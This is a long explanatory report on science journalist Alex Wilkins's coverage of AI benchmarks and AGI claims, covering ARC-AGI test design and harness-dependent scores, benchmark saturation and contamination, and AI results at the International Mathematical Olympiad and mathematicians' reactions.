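# Alex Wilkins's coverage of AI benchmark results and claims of AGI

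## Who Alex Wilkins is and which AI reports are his

Alex Wilkins is a UK-based science journalist who covers physics, space and technology for the weekly magazine New Scientist. His technology reporting includes the results of tests on artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The fullest account of his career is Live Forever Club's *Alex Wilkins*, a profile on a longevity group's website, last updated on 19 February 2025. According to the profile, he studied physics at King's College London and took a master's degree in digital journalism at Goldsmiths. As of that update, he wrote a bimonthly column on trends in AI research, discussed his reporting on the podcast New Scientist Weekly, interviewed scientists for the podcast Intelligence Squared and hosted panels at the magazine's live events. Kirker Holidays' *Alex Wilkins*, a shorter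 biography from a tour company that employs him as a lecturer, also mentions the column and the physics training, and lists more than six years of experience in science and technology journalism.

Only a minority of Wilkins's work is about AI. He wrote a story for a 2024 issue of New Scientist on the gas that surrounds galaxies, for example. Of the 19 posts that Wilkins (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky between 19 February and 20 August, roughly half are about space and two are about AI.

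In August 2025, his Bluesky profile still described him as a journalist with New Scientist. That December, Prowly's *Alex Wilkins*, a profile in a contact database for public-relations staff, listed recent articles from the magazine under his name. It gave his job title as "Trainee News Reporter", which seems odd for someone with six years in journalism. None of these profiles is recent enough to establish what he does in December 2026.

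A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a system's score is the percentage it gets right. In HumanEval, a system writes short computer programs, and its score is the share that pass automatic checks.

AGI is, roughly, AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, though some definitions require only most such tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program, which is good at one thing. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal, so a record benchmark score often prompts talk of AGI. But a high score alone doesn't show that a system is AGI, because a benchmark tests a finite list of tasks and AGI would have to handle nearly all the cognitive tasks a person can.

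### The AI articles

Good evidence ties Wilkins to at least three articles about AI:

- Wilkins (2024), in *We need to think differently about artificial intelligence*, interviewed Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge. The piece ran to four pages in the issue of 21 September 2024 (volume 263, issue 3509, pages 40–43).
- Wilkins (2025), in *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, reported that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. It appeared in August 2025 (volume 267, issue 3554, page 10).
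- "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down" dealt with the model that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025.

Academic Search Ultimate, a database of periodicals that libraries use, lists Wilkins as the author of the interview and the olympiad report. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a critical essay in the online AI publication Obsolete, names him as the writer of the GPT-5 article, quotes a sentence of his and reports his answer when Obsolete asked him to back it up. The essay is arguably better proof of authorship than a catalogue entry, but it doesn't give the article's issue or page number.

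Records like these show that an article exists and who wrote it, but they are poor evidence of anything more detailed. The catalogue entry for the Lawrence interview has no abstract, so it doesn't show which of Lawrence's opinions Wilkins challenged. The abstract for the olympiad report covers both the companies' celebration and the caution of some mathematicians, but the database carries a warning that its abstracts may be abridged. Only the full text would show how much room Wilkins gave each side, how early in the story the caution came, and what tone he took.

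Two further articles are very probably his. On 7 May 2025 he posted a link to a New Scientist story about Foresight, an AI model trained on the records of 57 million National Health Service patients in England. He called such training "a massive legal and ethical grey area" and wrote that the model might one day help doctors predict disease, but that it was unclear whether it could ever do so without breaking the law. On 19 February he had linked to a story about a Microsoft tool that generates video-game footage. On whether it could lead to games designed entirely by AI, he wrote, "Probably not anytime soon." A link is weaker evidence of authorship than a byline, since reporters also promote their colleagues' work, but the posts are still useful because they are in his own unedited words. Neither is about a benchmark or AGI, but in both he accepts the technical result and doubts the larger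 use that people might expect to follow.

His feed does not list all of his articles, however. He posted about neither the olympiad report nor the GPT-5 article, though both were published in or close to the months the feed covers.

Prowly lists more headlines under his name, apparently from late 2025. One is about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that helps mathematicians with research, another is about using a computer to settle a long dispute over a 500-page proof, and a third is about Google's AI chips. The most relevant to benchmarks is "Google's Gemini 3 model keeps the AI hype train going – for now". According to its summary line, the model reportedly beat its rivals on several benchmarks, but reliability problems left concerns about an AI bubble. If Wilkins wrote that story, it belongs with the GPT-5 article as reporting on how much test results mean. But the Prowly entry has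 no dates or issue numbers and gives an improbable job title, so without a catalogue record these headlines are best treated as leads. Editors usually write headlines and summary lines, so even a confirmed byline would not show that Wilkins chose the phrase "hype train".

### The dispute over the GPT-5 article

A critic has publicly questioned Wilkins's use of benchmarks only once, over his GPT-5 article. He had written that GPT-5 "has improved on GPT-4" but that on many benchmarks the gain was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Obsolete asked him which benchmarks he meant. Wilkins replied that models released years apart are hard to compare because many of the older tests have fallen out of use. He then gave two examples, MMLU and HumanEval.

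Obsolete set other measures against them. One was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems for a model to fix. Another was the "time horizon" devised by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of programming task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, here 50 per cent. The figures that Obsolete reports are these:

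| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | a few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | no figure | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| METR time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Wilkins's sentence is accurate for his two tests, but GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's gain on either. GPT-4 gained 42 points on MMLU, leaving only 14, and 67 points on HumanEval, leaving 33, so even perfect scores from GPT-5 would have been smaller leaps. A test is called saturated when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The research group Epoch AI had the same problem when it compared the three models, and noted that OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93 per cent on MMLU, and its o4-mini 99 per cent on HumanEval, before GPT-5 came out.

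Percentage points are also only one way to measure a leap. Epoch AI, which used points itself for simplicity, warned that going from 90 to 95 per cent is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50 to 55. If we compare failure rates instead, the later step on HumanEval becomes the larger one. The failure rate fell from 100 per cent to 33 with GPT-4, a factor of three, and from 33 to under 7 with GPT-5, a factor of five. On MMLU the earlier step is still larger, because the failure rate fell fourfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a few more points cannot match that.

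Obsolete's own evidence is uneven. The jump on SWE-bench Verified is enormous, but there is no figure for GPT-3, so the two leaps cannot be compared. The time horizon is a better measure for this comparison because it has no ceiling and covers all three models. Epoch AI puts the improvement at 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The later leap was somewhat smaller here too, and Obsolete concedes that this suggests a relative slowdown. But that leap also took less time, 29 months against 34. The horizon doubled about every 6.6 months before GPT-4 and about every 6.2 months after it, so the rate of improvement did not slow.

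Wilkins's sentence is therefore defensible, because he compared successive versions of a model, and on several measures the latest improvement was smaller. The headline's claim that "AI progress is slowing down" is about speed, and saturated tests cannot support it. Obsolete's broadest complaint was that journalists were judging GPT-5 against rival models a few months old and ignoring its predecessors. That does not apply to Wilkins, whose quoted sentence is about the predecessors. His comparison was weak because of the choice of tests, and his reply suggests that he knew it was weak.

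### Articles by other journalists

Jeremy Hsu wrote New Scientist's well-known article of 20 December 2024 on OpenAI's o3 model and AGI, though it is easy to credit to Wilkins by mistake. OpenAI announced o3 that month, and the model did strikingly well on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in order to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives its scores as 75.7 per cent and, with far more computing power, 87.5 per cent. In the headline, New Scientist acknowledged the result but denied that o3 was AGI, so a reader who credited the article to Wilkins could wrongly cite it as evidence of his scepticism.

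The magazine also ran a story in March 2023 about GPT-4's exam scores and one in 2025 about ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the test that o3 took. It is not established who wrote them, and their subject matter alone is no reason to attribute them to Wilkins. Live Forever Club says he has reported on "the frontiers of artificial general intelligence", but it names no article on the subject.

Alex Wilkins can also be confused with Joe Wilkins, who writes for the technology site Futurism. Joe Wilkins's article *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* likewise treated GPT-5 as a sign that progress was slowing, and quoted the long-standing OpenAI critic Gary Marcus. It is much blunter than the one sentence known from Alex Wilkins's New Scientist article, so confusing the two reporters would make Alex Wilkins look more dismissive of AI than the evidence supports.

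### A comparison from astronomy

Wilkins's clearest statement of when to believe a claim comes from his coverage of K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star, where astronomers reported possible signs of life in April 2025. On 17 April he wrote that sensational claims of life elsewhere "are just that - claims". He said verifying them would take more work from independent groups, more data and a real look at explanations that do not involve life, and that it might take years or never happen. This is evidence of a habit in his science reporting, not of a view on AI.

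On 20 May Wilkins reported that the astronomers had reanalysed their data and found more molecules that could account for the apparent sign of life. By 28 July new observations had turned up no strong evidence for it, and he wrote that the best hope for alien life seemed to be "fading away".

The May post also shows how much a headline can differ from the reporter's own emphasis. New Scientist's headline described the astronomers as doubling down on their claim, while Wilkins, linking to the same article, told his followers that the picture was getting "much, much murkier".

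## What a benchmark score shows, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

No article firmly attributed to Wilkins covers the ARC-AGI tests. They are still useful for understanding what a score can establish, because ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs them, publishes its test conditions in detail and has twice explained why it did not regard a record result as AGI.

### How an ARC-AGI puzzle works

A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, starts with a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct.

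In an invented example, the first pair shows a blue square with a red cell some distance to its left, then the same square moved left until it touches the red cell. In the second pair, a green L-shape moves up to touch a red cell. The new grid has a yellow cross with a red cell below it. Most people quickly see that they should slide the cross down, although nobody has told them that red cells matter and the shape's colour doesn't.

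Chollet, who published the test in 2019, wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill rather than how many skills it already has. A model trained on much of the internet has plenty of the stored knowledge that helps in a law exam. An ARC-AGI puzzle requires little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones should be of limited use.

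Language models did badly on it for years. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5 per cent in 2024. But according to ARC Prize, simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50 per cent years earlier. So even on this test, a fairly good score did not require anything like human reasoning.

### The o3 test

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3 on 100 unpublished "semi-private" puzzles, using two settings that OpenAI chose. The model scored 75.7 per cent with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 samples per puzzle and about 172 times the computing power.

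The extra 12 points were expensive. Based on the price of a later model, o3-pro, ARC Prize now estimates the cost at $26 a puzzle for the first setting and $4,560 for the second, or $456,000 for all 100 puzzles. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

Chollet, whom the software developer Simon Willison (2024) names as the author of ARC Prize's post, called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He guessed that o3 was searching through many possible chains of reasoning and picking the promising ones, but he had no access to its workings. He gave two main reasons for thinking that o3 was not AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9 per cent of a public set of 400 even at the expensive setting. Early tests also suggested that it might score under 30 per cent on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person with no training would score over 95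 per cent. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, which ARC Prize publishes for that purpose. The 100 test puzzles were not among them. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much of the score came from familiarity with the format.

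The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one reported in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the changes, which include that the released model had less computing power per question, and that OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and had not trained it directly on the puzzles. It scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. Anyone who read about o3 in December and used it in May was therefore using a model that scored at least 20 points lower.

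At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82 per cent of those were right. ARC Prize refused to treat this as a score, because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles. Counting the missing answers as wrong lowers the figure to about 30 per cent.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of questions it has never seen, and 20 of the 100 questions on a test have leaked into its training data. If it has memorised those 20, it gets them all right, plus 48 of the other 80 (60 per cent), and scores 68 per cent. It would rank above a stronger, uncontaminated model that can solve 66 per cent of unseen questions.

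The usual remedy is a held-out test set, whose questions the testers keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. This guards against the ordinary kind of leak, in which questions spread across the web and end up in training data. It does not prevent training on similar questions, as happened with the o3 preview. The set is also not completely secret when a company runs its model on its own servers, because the testers have to send the questions there, which is why ARC Prize calls its set semi-private. Good results on grid puzzles may not carry over to other kinds of work, even if the puzzles stay secret.

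One way to check for contamination is to compare scores on public and hidden questions. At the cheaper setting, the o3 preview scored 82.8 per cent on the 400 public puzzles and 75.7 per cent on the 100 hidden ones. This gap of 7 points is weak evidence of contamination, because chance or a small difference in difficulty could explain it. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error from using a limited number of questions, is about 4 points for the hidden set and 2 for the public one, and the gap is only about one and a half times its own standard error.

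Chance error also matters when a test is saturated. For a score of 97 per cent on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 100), or about 1.7 points. If one model scores 97 and another 98, they differ by one question, and a fresh set of 100 could easily reverse the order. A reporter who writes that the second model "beats" the first describes the scores correctly but has little reason to think it is the better model.

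This has now happened to ARC-AGI-1. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, ten entries from June to November 2026 tie at exactly 98.5 per cent, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2 to 95.8 per cent, with a standard error of a little over 2 points, so that test barely separates the leaders either. ARC-AGI-1 still distinguishes between weaker models, though. Two released in October scored 74 and 22.7 per cent.

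### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A puzzle might combine several rules, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The released o3 scored 2.9 per cent at best. By December, ARC Prize (2025) reported, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026, about 15 months after the launch of a test that was supposed to show how far o3 was from AGI.

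ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player has to find out by acting which cells form objects, what each action does and what counts as winning.

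The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level of every game without exceeding that level's baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

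Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two of the leading models at the time. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

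### The two Astra scores

Both scores are for the same model on the same hidden games. The difference is the harness, the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long (compaction).

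The difference in reasoning effort between the two headline runs explains almost none of the gap in their scores. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 with the adapter. At lower levels, its score fell as low as 17.5 per cent with the standard harness but never below 96.7 with the adapter, even at the setting labelled "none". Astra's main handicap seems to have been not retaining its earlier reasoning, since more reasoning per move only partly made up for the lack of memory. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the 99.9 per cent run against $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent one.

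OpenAI had already argued in July for using such a harness with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researchers found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its own products.

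OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but Chollet accepted much of its argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. The people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, which helps OpenAI's case.

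The case against the higher figure is mostly about whether models can be compared fairly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* has the bluntest version in its title. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under them. Each company's own settings may help its models by a different amount, which Chollet conceded was "a potential parity issue". He thought using those settings was acceptable if testers clearly report them and the cost.

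Later results show that the issue is real. The standard scores for the newer models below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a small technology news site's account of the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

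OpenAI announced on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. That is true of the best scores, which are now too close together to be of much use, but the standard scores still separate the leading models widely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard scores and 2 points behind on the best scores.

A harness can also do much more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3, with no change to the model itself. However, Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun the games that went badly, and kept the better score. If ARC Prize accepted such results, a high score might reflect the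 ingenuity of whoever wrote the harness.

But unlike Schema, which comes with a strategy for working out an unfamiliar game, the adapter contains no advice about games and only preserves the model's own reasoning. The 99.9 per cent score is therefore the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn these games. The 62.7 per cent score is a narrower measure of how well Astra plays when it can keep only its notes. It allows a comparison under identical conditions, but people did not play under that restriction and customers need not use the model that way.

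Even the higher figure is not proof of AGI, although OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era" when it launched Astra. At the maximum setting with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI, and admits that it was wrong. It calls the result a major milestone but does not claim AGI, because the games are small, their rules never change and each has a definite goal. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was also impressed, but argued that the key unknown is how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

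### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Chollet's 2024 criterion suggests a different sort of test, made up of things that people find easy and AI still gets wrong. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, does this with 544 questions in text and images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers released only about a fifth of them.

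On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. When the researchers gave credit only if a model was right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86 per cent. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The single-try score is the relevant one for a person checking one answer, but the consistency score is closer to what matters for a company that wants software to read thousands of documents unattended.

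The top five models solved every family when they needed only one success in four tries, so the failures were mostly lapses rather than a lack of ability. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. It had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but was thus inconsistent on roughly one family in 13 in this exam.

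Tasks of the kind Chollet described therefore still exist, but the researchers had to search for them. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam is much harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions would be. The questions are "easy" only in the sense that Kelly and colleagues aimed for tasks a majority of people can complete. People who can count coffee mugs sometimes miscount them too.

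## The 2025 mathematical olympiad and the problem of checking a result

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, and students have to write a full proof, not just an answer. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved the first five problems, scoring 35 of the 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Neither model solved the sixth problem, on which only six of the 630 students got full marks.

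According to the library abstract of Wilkins's report, mathematicians were cautious because the companies had disclosed little about how their models worked, and because the models had written their proofs in ordinary language, which is harder to verify than the programming language earlier systems used. The experts mentioned in the abstract wanted more details and formal proofs.

### Formal proofs and written proofs

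A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check each step. Google DeepMind's olympiad systems of 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, depended on such languages. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which many mathematicians also use. Luong and Lockhart (2025) write in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts first had to translate the problems into these languages, and that the computation took two to three days. The systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, reaching the silver-medal standard. In 2025, Google's and OpenAI's models both read the official problems and wrote their proofs in English within the students' time limit.

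Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) quotes a short step from OpenAI's solution to Problem 3 that shows what changed. The model needed to show that an odd prime r cannot divide rⁿ − 1. Tidied up, its reasoning was that r divides rⁿ, so rⁿ − 1 is one less than a multiple of r and r cannot divide it.

Most readers would accept this step at once, although it relies on r dividing rⁿ, which is true only if n is at least 1. If n is 0, then rⁿ − 1 is 0, and every prime divides 0. The model did not mention the condition in this step. A human grader has to remember that the problem concerns only positive whole numbers and judge that the omission is harmless, as it is here. Lean accepts "r divides rⁿ" only with a proof that n is not zero. A written olympiad proof contains many steps like this, and the grader has to decide whether each one is obvious, badly explained or wrong.

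Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Problem 1 in 2025 asked for every number k for which a certain arrangement of lines exists, and the answer is 0, 1 and 3. If the formal version were written carelessly, a system could answer "all the k for which the arrangement exists", which is true but useless, and Lean would accept it. Myers (2025), who posted Lean versions of the five non-geometry problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, noted that all five asked solvers to "determine" an answer in this way. Myers argued that companies reporting formal results should agree on one version of each problem, and that they deserve criticism for evading comparison if they don't.

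The experts in Wilkins's report were asking for something achievable. The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, noted that the start-up Harmonic had posted formal proofs for five of the 2025 problems and that ByteDance's system had solved four. But people had to rewrite the questions for these systems, and the systems still needed days to solve them.

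Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that the team had developed techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, and that olympiad proofs were a good test because experts need hours to grade them. Such techniques would be useful beyond the olympiad, because most of the work that people want from AI cannot be translated into Lean.

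### Whether the score was right

IMO coordinators, the people who grade the students, marked Google's answers. Google was in the first group of companies to have this arrangement. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, then confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow.

OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof independently and settled the scores by unanimous agreement. Its result was therefore unofficial, but the organisers had not found anything wrong with it. Willison (2025) quotes Brown's explanation that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to enter a Lean version of the contest, and that the company declined because it was working on ordinary language. The company said that nobody had offered it an ordinary-language version.

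The companies also disagreed about timing. OpenAI published on the Saturday, just after the closing ceremony. Brown said an IMO board member had asked only that it wait until the ceremony was over. Google waited until Monday. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said the board had asked every laboratory to wait until independent experts had verified the results.

The official marking may have been less careful than it sounds. Evan Chen's *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) explains that before the exam, the organisers draw up a marking scheme for each problem that sets the marks for partial progress. Coordinators then apply it to the students' work. But in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, an online forum post, a coordinator complained that company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking for marks on the spot. The coordinator added that no formal rules governed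 the AI entries, and advised scepticism about claims of official verification.

Strict marking could have mattered, because losing a single point would have turned either gold into a silver. OpenAI's entry was more at risk of losing one. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a collection of reactions, Ernest Davis compared OpenAI's proofs to an informal talk by someone not very good at giving talks, but thought Google's could go into a textbook almost unedited.

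However, both companies published their proofs, so anyone with the training could check them. Epoch AI compared the proofs with a reference solution and found no logical gaps. A strict coordinator might still have deducted a point from OpenAI for style, but there is now little reason to doubt that both models solved the five problems.

### Whether the conditions matched

OpenAI responded to doubts about fairness by saying that its model had followed the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, and no internet or other tools. It also said it had not built the model specifically for the IMO. Google's model kept to the same time limit and used no tools, but Google had trained it further on mathematical problems and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems. Students also study old solutions but cannot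 take them into the exam, and Google did not make clear whether its model could consult the collection during the test.

A time limit also constrains a computer less than a person, because a computer can follow many lines of reasoning at once, as both companies' models did. Riehl said the common practice of generating several solutions and submitting the best is like having a group of students work separately and hand in only their strongest answer. The advantage can be large. When the testing project MathArena gave the 2025 problems to models already on sale, each attempt consisted of 32 solutions, which the model judged against one another in a knockout tournament. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 when it had four such attempts, or 128 solutions.

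Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate the models' methods, including how much computing power they used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google acknowledged this limit in a footnote to its announcement. The doubt about the 2025 entries has never been resolved. It weakens any comparison with the students, but matters much less if we only want to know whether a machine can produce such proofs.

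In 2026 the arrangements were tighter and the scores were higher. The Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei both announced perfect scores of 42. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had a deadline for submitting answers. RedNote said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the IMO had graded its model's solutions. The organisers still could not tell from the answers alone how a model had produced them. But Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reported that RedNote had also promised to release its model, which would let others try to reproduce the score.

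Deedy Das, an American investor, reported that four other models had also scored 42 on the same problems. Only seven of the 666 students got that score. The best models now score too high on the IMO for it to show which of them is better.

### Whether contest skill carries over to research

Many mathematicians doubted that olympiad results meant much for research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, quoted by Riehl, recalled that he had arrived at university with an IMO gold medal and been no use to the research mathematicians there. Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), pointed out that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Marcus's *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* called the prediction that "world-class" AI mathematicians would exist within a year "pure fantasy".

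Epoch AI objected more specifically that the 2025 problems were a poor test of progress. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, so the rise from 28 points to 35 did not show that the new models could solve harder problems than the old ones. Epoch AI thought the real achievement was reliability, because each model had one submission per problem and made no errors in five long proofs.

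The laboratories expected the skill to carry over. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alex Wei of OpenAI said that models had progressed from school problems that take a good mathematician seconds, to contest questions that take about ten minutes, to IMO problems that take about 90 minutes. He expected the trend to continue. Junehyuk Jung, a mathematics professor at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, made a bolder forecast. South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* reports his view that mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to solve open research problems.

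Jung was right. About ten months later, in May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Mathematicians raise the alarm of AI threats to profession as tech encroaches* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026) describes as the hardest open questions in mathematics.

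This doubt has held up worst of those raised in 2025. Epoch AI's narrower point, that a set of fairly easy problems was weak evidence of what would come next, is still right, but the sceptics who expected a long wait were wrong. The abstract of Wilkins's report does not mention doubts about research, and the cautions it gives about transparency and verification have held up better.

### Famous problems as a benchmark

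Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but argued that companies are harming mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark.

They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until students could learn them from a textbook. When a company rushes to announce an AI solution, there may be no proper write-up, no account of which methods are new and little credit for earlier work, so people may understand the subject no better than before.

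Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. An earlier warning had come in June, when a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the declaration, said in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that the laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment.

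More than 7,200 people signed the September declaration within five days. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not, and he gave his reasons in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy, he had tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a useful fact about sequences of powers. But he denied that understanding must always come first. He wrote that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and that he did not want to tell them their temperament was wrong.

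Proofs and Prompts published two other replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, so formally verified machine proofs would simply add to their tools. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades. His criticism is fair, because the medallists proposed no specific change to how their profession hires or rewards people.

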